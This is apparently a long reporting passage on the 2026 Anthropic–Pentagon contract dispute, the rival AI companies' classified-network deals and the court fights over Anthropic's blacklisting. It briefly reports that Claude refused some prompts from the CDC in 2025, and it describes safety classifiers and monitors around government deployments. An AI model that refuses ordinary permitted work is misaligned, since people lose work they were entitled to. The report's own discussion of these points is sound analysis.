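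The Pentagon has dealt with some of these problems by adding image generation and a tool for building agents. By the August launch, according to Lopez, it also offered free live and recorded training for each model. Other problems lasted longer. A commentary that DefenseScoop published in spring 2026 credited the portal with processing data securely but complained of "clunky workarounds" that slowed people down when they tried to use it in their daily work.

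## Why did Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic refused because terms allowing "all lawful uses" would have let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire with no human involved, and the company wanted the contract to rule out both. It objected to almost nothing else. Pentagon officials answered that they had no interest in either use, and that a supplier should not add its own rules to the law. In several of the cases they argued over, such as missile defense, both sides would have allowed the use and disagreed only about who should make the final decision. They seem to have disagreed about the use itself when it came to analyzing data bought in bulk on Americans, and by Anthropic's account that was the deciding issue in the last offer.

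### What Anthropic had accepted

By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the undisputed facts in the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. During the talks, the company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said that the company supported every lawful national security use apart from the two exceptions, and that to its knowledge these had not affected "a single government mission". The second claim is weak evidence because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

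Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, recalls starting from much stricter terms. After taking over the department's AI work in August 2025, he read the existing contracts. "There's 25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do," he told Pirate Wires (2026). He said the terms banned planning kinetic strikes, meaning attacks with bombs, missiles or other physical force. He blamed Biden officials for signing such terms, although the Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic dates from July 2025, six months into Trump's second term. Neither side has published the old terms, so Michael may be right about what they contained. But Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions by the end, so the 25 pages do not explain why the talks failed.

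### Mass domestic surveillance

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) set out the company's reasons on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these records into profiles on a huge scale. He argued that where this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with the technology.

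A promise to stay within the law did not answer his concern, because the practice he objected to could be legal. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said of analyzing purchased data in bulk, "That actually isn't illegal. It was just never useful before the era of AI." He said that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. In his emails to Michael, he also objected on technical grounds, saying that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

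Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, replied publicly that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance. Michael told Pirate Wires that the Pentagon was not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security and that mass surveillance was "not our business". But in the same interview he defended the use of purchased data, asking why Anthropic could buy databases and scrape the internet when he could not. According to the article, the Pentagon uses commercial data to fine-tune its AI and to build intelligence profiles of how people generally behave.

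Michael's comparison is not very convincing. Amodei was worried about a government compiling files on individual citizens, and an AI company that gathers text to train a model has no power to arrest or prosecute anyone. Still, the two Pentagon statements are compatible if officials do not consider analyzing purchased data to be surveillance. In that case, both sides could sincerely oppose "mass surveillance" and still disagree about what Claude should be allowed to do.

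### Fully autonomous weapons

The second exception covered weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets", in Amodei's words. He wrote that today's models are not reliable enough for this and would endanger troops and civilians. He added that such weapons lack the judgment of trained soldiers and need guardrails that do not yet exist. But he called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy.

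The exception for fully autonomous weapons was provisional, since Amodei accepted that they might one day be critical to national defense. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making its models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic called mass domestic surveillance, however, a violation of fundamental rights, and a more capable model would make that problem worse.

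Pentagon officials gave different answers about autonomous weapons. Parnell said the department had no interest in deploying them. Michael said it did want autonomous capability, and gave the example of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield based partly in space. He said there might be 90 seconds to stop an incoming missile, and that software would have to tell the warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to fire. He argued that the Pentagon already had plenty of policies and safety tests to control such systems.

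Michael himself said that Anthropic was amenable to Golden Dome, so the two sides did not disagree about it in substance. They disagreed about where to set the limits on use. Anthropic offered an exception for missile defense, but Michael rejected separate rules for defense altogether. In an email quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon saw "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons. He had a point, since a laser that can destroy an incoming drone may also be able to hit a crewed aircraft.

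Anthropic's terms would still have ruled out using Claude in, for example, a drone that hunts for tanks on its own. It is unclear whether the Pentagon wanted to use Claude that way. Parnell's statement suggests that it did not, and the published email excerpts include no such request. So the known disagreement over the weapons exception was mostly about who would decide on future uses. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes an unnamed Pentagon official's practical objection to the exceptions: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

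### The December meeting

Michael described the talks as three months of "knockdown, drag-out negotiations", in which he tried to think of every wartime case that might need an exception. In one case, a swarm of hundreds of drones attacks a sleeping base at night, and only an automated laser can respond in time. Michael says Anthropic's team agreed to an exception for that.

He then asked about a barrage of hypersonic missiles. According to Michael, Anthropic's people said this might be an exception too, "but just call me every time something happens". He repeated the claim in a sworn declaration that dates the exchange to 4 December 2025. Albergotti also placed it in early December, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) put it in January.

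An Anthropic spokesman called the story "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed wording would have allowed missile defense. Michael said that 20 people in the room could confirm his version. He also used the exchange to make a more serious accusation, that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations. AIChief reported that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that no employee had ever asked for such a role. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions in any way beyond its usage policies.

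Someone from Anthropic may well have said something like "call us" about a case the draft did not yet cover. That would have been a foolish answer to a question about a 90-second attack, but not a demand to approve operations. The terms Anthropic was willing to sign matter more than a disputed remark. The Pentagon had the drafts, and officials have not publicly produced one that contradicts the spokesman.

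### January and the Venezuela raid

After weeks of silence, Michael emailed Amodei in January that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei repeated his two limits. On 15 January he explained his proposed safeguards in detail. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles".

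By then the dispute was public. Reuters reported in January that Anthropic's representatives had raised concerns about spying on Americans and about weapons targeting without enough human oversight. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In an essay published that month, Amodei called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies".

Michael believes that Anthropic leaked the talks to attract OpenAI's researchers and customers who dislike Trump. He called the two exceptions "red herrings" chosen because they sounded frightening. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the stance did win support from Anthropic's employees and could help with recruiting. But Amodei defended the same two limits in private emails with Michael, which does not support the idea that they were invented for the press. Both men also complained about the news coverage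 in those emails.

The military's capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in early January worsened the dispute. The military reportedly used Claude in the raid through Palantir, and someone at Anthropic later asked Palantir about Claude's part in it. Alarmed, a Palantir executive told the Pentagon. Michael says Anthropic was seeking classified information and implied that it might withdraw the software or add a guardrail if it disapproved of an operation. Anthropic denies this and says it discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

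The court record does little to support Michael's reading. It does not show whether Anthropic's question was about Claude's performance, the ethics of the raid or something else. Michael cited nothing the company did to stop the use. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how the military had used its tools. In an internal memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that the use Anthropic had questioned was "clearly permitted" under its terms.

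The raid did make Pentagon leaders realize how much they depended on one supplier. Michael recalled on the *All-In* podcast that he had wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during "the next fight like this one" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). This worry was reasonable, since Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had to work with it and its contractors to fix the problem.

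But the contract exceptions could not have caused such a failure. Judge Lin listed it as undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon. Claude Gov ran with a monitor that scored prompts for risk but could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The commentator thezvi had described filters that could block requests, but the court's account is better evidence. Dropping the exceptions would not have protected the Pentagon from an outage or from a refusal trained into the model. A second supplier might have, and Michael, who said "I need redundancy," went looking for one.

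### The ultimatum

The two sides were still exchanging drafts in mid-February. On the 15th, Amodei wrote to Michael that the exchanges over legal wording might have obscured some of what Anthropic meant, according to the part of the email published in *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026).

On 24 February Amodei and Heck met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over it. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. Albergotti reported that Amodei again said the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defense.

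Hegseth ended the meeting by giving Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, 27 February (5:01 in most news reports), to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other federal agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei later called the two threats contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it.

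Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers, at least for some work. Officials said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's wording for unclassified systems, and that xAI had also signed for classified ones. Michael, who was negotiating with xAI's competitor Anthropic, held stock in xAI, according to his financial disclosures. The Next Web linked this to scrutiny of his role, though it does not prove that he acted to help xAI.

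The Pentagon could also have canceled the contract. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that canceling the contract was the solution and that going after the company was a "whole other layer of escalation".

### The last drafts

On 26 February Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's latest wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines". That evening he refused publicly, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". Michael replied on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to personally control the American military.

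The only detailed description available of the final offer in Anthropic's own words comes from an angry memo that Amodei sent to employees on 27 February. In the passage quoted by techyes, he wrote that near the end the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's current terms if the company deleted one phrase, about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He said the phrase "exactly matched this scenario we were most worried about" and that he found the request "very suspicious".

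Amodei wrote the memo within hours of the breakdown. He soon apologized for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and said that it did not reflect his considered views, but he did not address the claim about the phrase. Michael's public account is much vaguer. He said that Anthropic "just couldn't get there" and that Amodei's "politburo" of advisers had slowed everything down.

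Amodei's account comes from one side of the dispute, but it is plausible because it fits what Michael said about purchased data. If it is accurate, the Pentagon was willing to accept some limits on both surveillance and weapons, but would not give up a kind of data analysis that it considered lawful and Anthropic considered the main danger.

### 27 February

At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and said it was trying to dictate how the military fights.

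A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which immediately disputed the order's legality. In its statement that day, the company said neither the Pentagon nor the White House had contacted it directly about the status of the talks.

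Trump's language suggests that politics played a part in the dispute, as well as the contract. Amodei had opposed the administration on state AI laws and on chip exports to China. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies the use of AI in war, called the dispute "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". Politics may help explain why the government went much further than ending a contract. It explains less about Anthropic's refusal, because Amodei had been defending the same two limits in private for months.

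Meanwhile, Michael had been negotiating with OpenAI. The Decoder reported that he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were settling the last details by phone at 10 p.m. that Friday.

The announcements did not immediately end the talks with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about his latest draft: "I think we are very close here." He attached new wording and said he was running out of time. The next day he wrote publicly that there was no active negotiation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported the opposite that day, and Amodei spoke of "productive conversations" over the previous several days.

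Judge Lin found the 4 March email difficult to reconcile with Michael's memo from two days earlier, which called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been "within inches" of a deal.

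## On what terms did other companies put models on classified networks?

xAI, OpenAI and Google each accepted a lawful-use standard for classified networks between February and April 2026, and five more companies joined them on 1 May. OpenAI is the only one that has published any of its clauses, which restrict surveillance more firmly than weapons. Google's contract reportedly has softer limits and obliges the company to adjust its safeguards when the government asks. Almost nothing is known about the terms of the other deals. By early October the Pentagon had reportedly stopped using Claude.

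### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

Four days before OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, a source in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) said the company was "not close to getting a deal". The Pentagon had just revived the talks because it might soon need a replacement for Claude. thezvi writes that the two sides began negotiating the final deal on a Wednesday and signed it that Friday. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". On 28 February OpenAI published two paragraphs of the contract, one on general use and weapons and one on surveillance.

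The first sentence allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided that use is "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". The military sets its own operational requirements, so only the protocols could restrict use beyond what the law already does, and OpenAI did not publish which protocols these are. Reason (2026) reported that about an hour after Altman announced the deal, State Department official Jeremy Lewin wrote that its terms came from the same "all lawful use" standard that xAI had accepted.

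Under the next sentence, the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit has no effect if no rule requires human control. The Pentagon's own directive uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and lets senior officials approve weapons that choose and attack targets without an operator. If they approved a drone that hunts tanks on its own, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the contract allowed OpenAI's model to direct it. OpenAI could reply that human judgment is a form of human control, but the contract does not settle the point.

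The contract likewise requires a person to make "other high-stakes decisions" only where existing rules already require a person's approval. It also requires thorough testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, as the directive already does.

OpenAI describes its limits more broadly than this. One of its three "red lines" rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, with no exception for uses that policy allows. In September 2026 its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects those red lines, but the published sentence on weapons does so only in part. Altman's phrase was "human responsibility for the use of force". Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, pointed out that this could mean holding someone accountable after a strike, whereas Anthropic wanted people involved before or during the decision.

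The surveillance paragraph begins with a promise that any handling of private information in intelligence work will comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other existing rules, which the Pentagon has to obey anyway. It then bars "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of "U.S. persons", a legal term that includes citizens and permanent residents. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told The Verge that such wording is "not a complete prohibition" and gives the company's leaders flexibility. She has a point, since officials could call almost any program constrained if it had a written procedure. The last sentence bars using the system for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and other laws allow it.

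Dave Kasten, head of policy at the AI research group Palisade Research, objected more broadly to the list of laws, writing that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years "had a legal memo saying it complied with those authorities". "Every" may be too strong, but a promise to obey the law is only as strict as the government's reading of it. The original paragraphs also did not mention purchased data, the issue over which Anthropic says its own talks failed.

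### The additions of 2 March

After a public backlash, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the two sides added two sentences to the agreement. Under the first, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal information.

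Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought this was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith. He wrote that intelligence agencies can already analyze commercial databases about Americans, and that language models will greatly increase what the agencies can do with that data. He then imagined himself as an "evil DOW General Counsel" looking for ways around the wording, in a post that thezvi reproduced.

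Carson's first way around the new sentence relies on the word "surveillance". The sentence cites FISA, which defines the term narrowly, mainly as intercepting communications. A government lawyer could say that searching purchased location records is only data analysis. Carson found "tracking" and "monitoring" harder to avoid, but both words suggest something that continues over time, so a single query about who had a Samsung phone near a particular street in Tulsa on 2 March might not count as either. He also thought a lawyer could exploit the words "the Department understands", since the contract could have said outright that the limitation prohibits these things.

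The argument about single queries is stronger. The second sentence expressly covers surveillance that uses purchased data. If using purchased data could never count as surveillance, those words would have no purpose, and courts generally avoid reading a contract that way. But nothing in the published text clearly forbids a long series of separate searches.

The word "intentionally" creates another gap. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, relayed a law firm chief executive's opinion that intent is harder to prove than recklessness or negligence. If a command loaded a foreign dataset into the model and it turned out to include records on thousands of Americans, the command could say it never meant to monitor them. In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) asked whether the Pentagon's agreements allow this kind of "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

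OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This could matter more than the disputed wording, because it would exclude the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has admitted buying phone location data. But the affirmation does not appear in the two sentences OpenAI quoted, so it is unclear whether it is part of the contract. The affirmation also seems to leave intelligence staff at the combatant commands free to use the service. The contract has a paragraph on intelligence activities, so the parties must have expected some intelligence use.

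Charlie Bullock, who researches AI law, called the additions a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that they did nothing about autonomous weapons. He was confused that the Pentagon had accepted them days after punishing Anthropic for requesting "something very similar". He suggested that officials might have been lashing out at Anthropic's leaders and cared little about the limits themselves. The difference in wording may also partly explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms. Amodei said the Pentagon wanted to delete a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". OpenAI's text prohibits deliberate tracking and monitoring, which leaves more room for analysis.

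### The safeguards OpenAI says it controls

OpenAI relies on technical safeguards at least as much as on the contract. It says it supplies its models only through a cloud, runs its own safety software there, and has employees with security clearances "in the loop". On this basis, it claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

The cloud-only rule excludes edge deployment, or running a model on a device in the field, such as a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That argument is reasonable for a drone that has to keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio link, but the rule does little to restrict software at a headquarters that picks targets and sends them to weapons. Glover reported that an unnamed source told The Verge that much of the identifying and tracking of targets already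 happens in the cloud, and that mass surveillance could hardly happen anywhere else. According to thezvi, Anthropic also thought the restriction made no difference.

More important, OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety software, can update the classifiers and will not supply models without safety training. It is unclear whether this gives OpenAI more control than Anthropic had. Claude Gov also came with classifiers and engineers who could monitor queries, according to thezvi, who does not know whether Anthropic's contract guaranteed either. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway". Such controls can block requests that nobody at OpenAI would otherwise know about.

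Mulligan also wrote that the Pentagon "was not asking us to modify how our models behave" and had told OpenAI to refuse whatever it wanted to. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates", which an OpenAI spokesperson says the company received and rejected. She may have meant only the final talks about classified networks, but the contract update that The Intercept linked to the request dates from 6 February, three weeks before the classified deal.

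The contract language that OpenAI published does not mention the cloud, the classifiers or the cleared staff. The amended contract that The Intercept obtained confirms that OpenAI's engineers will work with the military, but the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. That section could give OpenAI the discretion it claims, or it could mostly describe the Pentagon's own checks. Without seeing it, outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has to accept a refusal when the request is lawful. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but it could do so only if it knew about the breach.

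Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, requires the government to approve material changes to AI systems on which American forces depend, which makes OpenAI's position harder to assess. A new classifier that blocks more targeting requests might count as such a change. In July Warren asked whether OpenAI's terms were still the ones it had described in February, and the answer is not public.

### Does the contract freeze today's law?

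The Pentagon can rewrite many of the policies the contract cites. OpenAI says its models would remain subject to current standards even if the government loosened them, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". Mulligan likewise said that writing the laws into the contract protected OpenAI against later changes.

The published text supports this claim in one place. The sentence requiring testing cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, so OpenAI has a fair argument that the 2023 testing standards would continue to apply. But the sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy", without a date, and the surveillance paragraph refers to "applicable" directives. The years in the references to the National Security Act of 1947 and FISA of 1978 just identify the statutes, both of which Congress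 has amended many times.

Most of the lawyers whose opinions thezvi collected rejected the claim, although thezvi could see a case for it on the weapons directive. The law firm executive Howard consulted called "applicable laws" a "moving target". The 2 March additions also use the phrase "applicable laws", so they did not fix the problem.

The question began to matter in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. If a new version dropped the requirement for human judgment, the contract's sentence on weapons would probably follow it. OpenAI might still be able to insist on the old testing rules. An unpublished clause could tie the contract to the rest of the old directive, but OpenAI had good reason to quote such a clause when critics challenged the company in March.

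### xAI and Google

xAI was the first of the three to sign for classified systems. A defense official confirmed the deal on 23 February to Axios, which had already reported that xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard. The company did not respond to questions, and no clause of its agreement has become public. Later announcements name its parent company, SpaceX.

Google's agreement followed in late April. The Information reported it on the 28th, citing one person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. A source then confirmed to Axios that the deal used the "all lawful use" standard (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Google said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" serving national security on classified and unclassified projects (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI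 usage in classified projects*, 2026). It defended the deal to staff after nearly 600 employees signed a protest letter, Fortune (2026) reported.

eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the most detailed account of the contract's wording, from The Information. Google and the Pentagon agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

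This goes further than OpenAI's text in one respect, because the weapons it describes expressly include software for "target selection". But "should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's surveillance clauses. The human oversight condition may also apply to both halves of the sentence, which would allow even mass surveillance of Americans if someone supervised it appropriately. Google's statement to Axios had the same ambiguity. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticized his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

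Google also reportedly has to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, while OpenAI says it makes those decisions itself. If both accounts are right, this is the most important difference between the two deals, because the Pentagon could ask Google to remove a safeguard that it would have to accept from OpenAI. Axios called Google's contract the more permissive one. It is unclear whether Google may decline a request, or whether "settings" includes refusals trained into the model as well as the separate filters around it.

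Semafor's Albergotti reported, in an article on OpenAI's GenAI.mil deal, that Google and xAI had both removed some restrictions from the models themselves. The report did not establish which requests the changed models would accept, but it suggests that Google was willing to alter its models for the military before its classified agreement.

The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google and xAI papers it received. But those papers did not include the companies' contracts for classified networks, so this is only weak evidence that Google and xAI have less oversight than OpenAI. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the contracts.

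### The agreements of 1 May

On the morning of 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle a few hours later, so some reports count seven companies and others eight. The War Department's press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, says the companies will deploy their technology "for lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Level 6 (up to Secret) and Impact Level 7 (IL7). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

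The announcement made the deals sound more complete than they were. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still working out the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or how much it would pay, if anything.

The companies also supply different things. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run cloud services, although Microsoft's also offers OpenAI's models. Nvidia is best known for its chips but also publishes models. Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs, had not yet released a model to the public when Warren wrote to Hegseth in July. She asked him what criteria the Pentagon had used to select the startup.

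Emil Michael said on CNBC that the Pentagon had signed up both proprietary and open-source suppliers because relying on one partner was "irresponsible". He called open source a new effort for the department, although the Army's CamoGPT had been running publicly downloadable models on a classified network since 2024. Such models fit the Pentagon's demand because it can install and modify a copy itself, and the developer can't monitor that copy through its own servers. The developer's license could still restrict how the military uses the model, but the Pentagon has not published the licenses it accepted.

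According to a New York Times report that Warren cites, Pentagon officials also hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections to "any lawful use". Warren requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language than it offered Anthropic. She wanted answers by 20 July. The comparison below relies on what the companies, the Pentagon and reporters have disclosed.

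| Company | Permitted use | Limits on surveillance | Limits on weapons | Control of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No intentional domestic surveillance, including deliberate tracking through purchased data | Model may not direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI, by its own account; the contract's oversight section is secret |
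| xAI (SpaceX) | "All lawful use", according to Axios | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose", according to The Information | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, perhaps only if human oversight is lacking | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google reportedly helps adjust settings and filters at the government's request |
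| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | "Lawful operational use" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nvidia, Reflection AI | "Lawful operational use" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The press release names IL6 and IL7 for all eight companies. OpenAI's February statement refers only to "classified environments", so its original agreement may have covered fewer levels. It is unclear whether the May agreements replaced OpenAI's, xAI's and Google's earlier agreements or restated them.

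### Moving off Claude

The Pentagon signed replacements for Claude faster than it could install them. In February, defense officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and Trump gave the Pentagon six months, until late August, to do it. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected to need over a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). OpenAI's models were to reach the government through Amazon's cloud, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*.

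Scientific American explained that it was harder to rework everything the military and its contractors had built around Claude than to install another model. A prompt that gets a reliable summary from one model may get a poor one from another, so someone has to test each tool again.

Pentagon staff and contractors considered Claude better than the alternatives, Reuters reported on 19 March in a story carried by WDEZ. Some were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to go back to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. The Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models at the end of April. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

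On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not explain what the 90% measured. The share of users who had moved could differ greatly from the share of systems, and the last few systems may have been the hardest to move. Vincent reported that all the work on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting, had moved "months ago". If the June report of testing is right, Maven probably switched in early summer.

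Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He was in charge of the replacement and gave no test results or survey. But users may really have changed their minds, because OpenAI had released better models since March. At the same conference, another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as a connection to an email inbox, so the remark is not a comparison of the models themselves.

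The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, according to the Korean news article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The Pentagon had planned to stop by the end of August but found Claude embedded in too many systems. The article describes a delay of about two months, though the dates suggest it was closer to five weeks.

In early December, public evidence still pointed to a classified system without Claude. The appeals court in Washington had upheld Anthropic's blacklisting on 25 September (Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)), and the company's request for a rehearing was undecided in late November. Evidence of use is clearest for ChatGPT and Grok, which Michael said people were using on Maven. Google's Gemini has clearance and a contract, but officials have said less about who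 uses it for classified work. No public evidence yet shows a Reflection model in use.

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, may be an exception. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the agency was using Mythos despite the ban. Mythos is an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and it was not yet public at the time. The October report covered the Pentagon as a whole and did not make clear whether the NSA had stopped too. OpenAI's agreement, as the company described it in March, would not give the NSA a replacement.

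## Was the blacklisting of Anthropic lawful?

Two federal courts have given opposite answers. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation that Hegseth had made under another statute. Both rulings stand, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but Anthropic can do business with the rest of the government and with defense companies on their civilian work. A central claim in the government's original case was that Anthropic could alter or disable a model already installed on a military network, but by August the government no longer disputed that Anthropic could not do this.

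### What the designation is for

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems without the procedures it normally follows before suspending or barring a contractor. Congress created the power in 2010 because it worried that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. A hostile government might, for example, hide malicious code in a router the Pentagon later buys. In 2012 the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

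Hegseth used both that law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment called the 2018 act "rarely used".

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Pentagon | The head of any federal agency |
| What it covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Information technology more broadly |
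| The risk | That "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | That "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Findings required | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings |
| Warning to the supplier | None required by the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency may postpone in an emergency |
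| Where to challenge it | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down | Upheld |

A designation excludes a company from certain kinds of purchases, whether as a contractor or a subcontractor. Lin found nothing in section 3252 that lets the defense secretary stop other agencies from buying a company's products, or stop military contractors from doing business with it on unrelated work.

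### From a post on X to formal orders

Hegseth announced the designation on Friday, 27 February, before his staff had written down the reasons. On Monday, Michael, who was also leading the contract talks, wrote a four-page memo describing the risk. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on Tuesday, 3 March. Anthropic received a letter the next day but did not see the section 4713 determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued, according to Anthropic's appeal brief.

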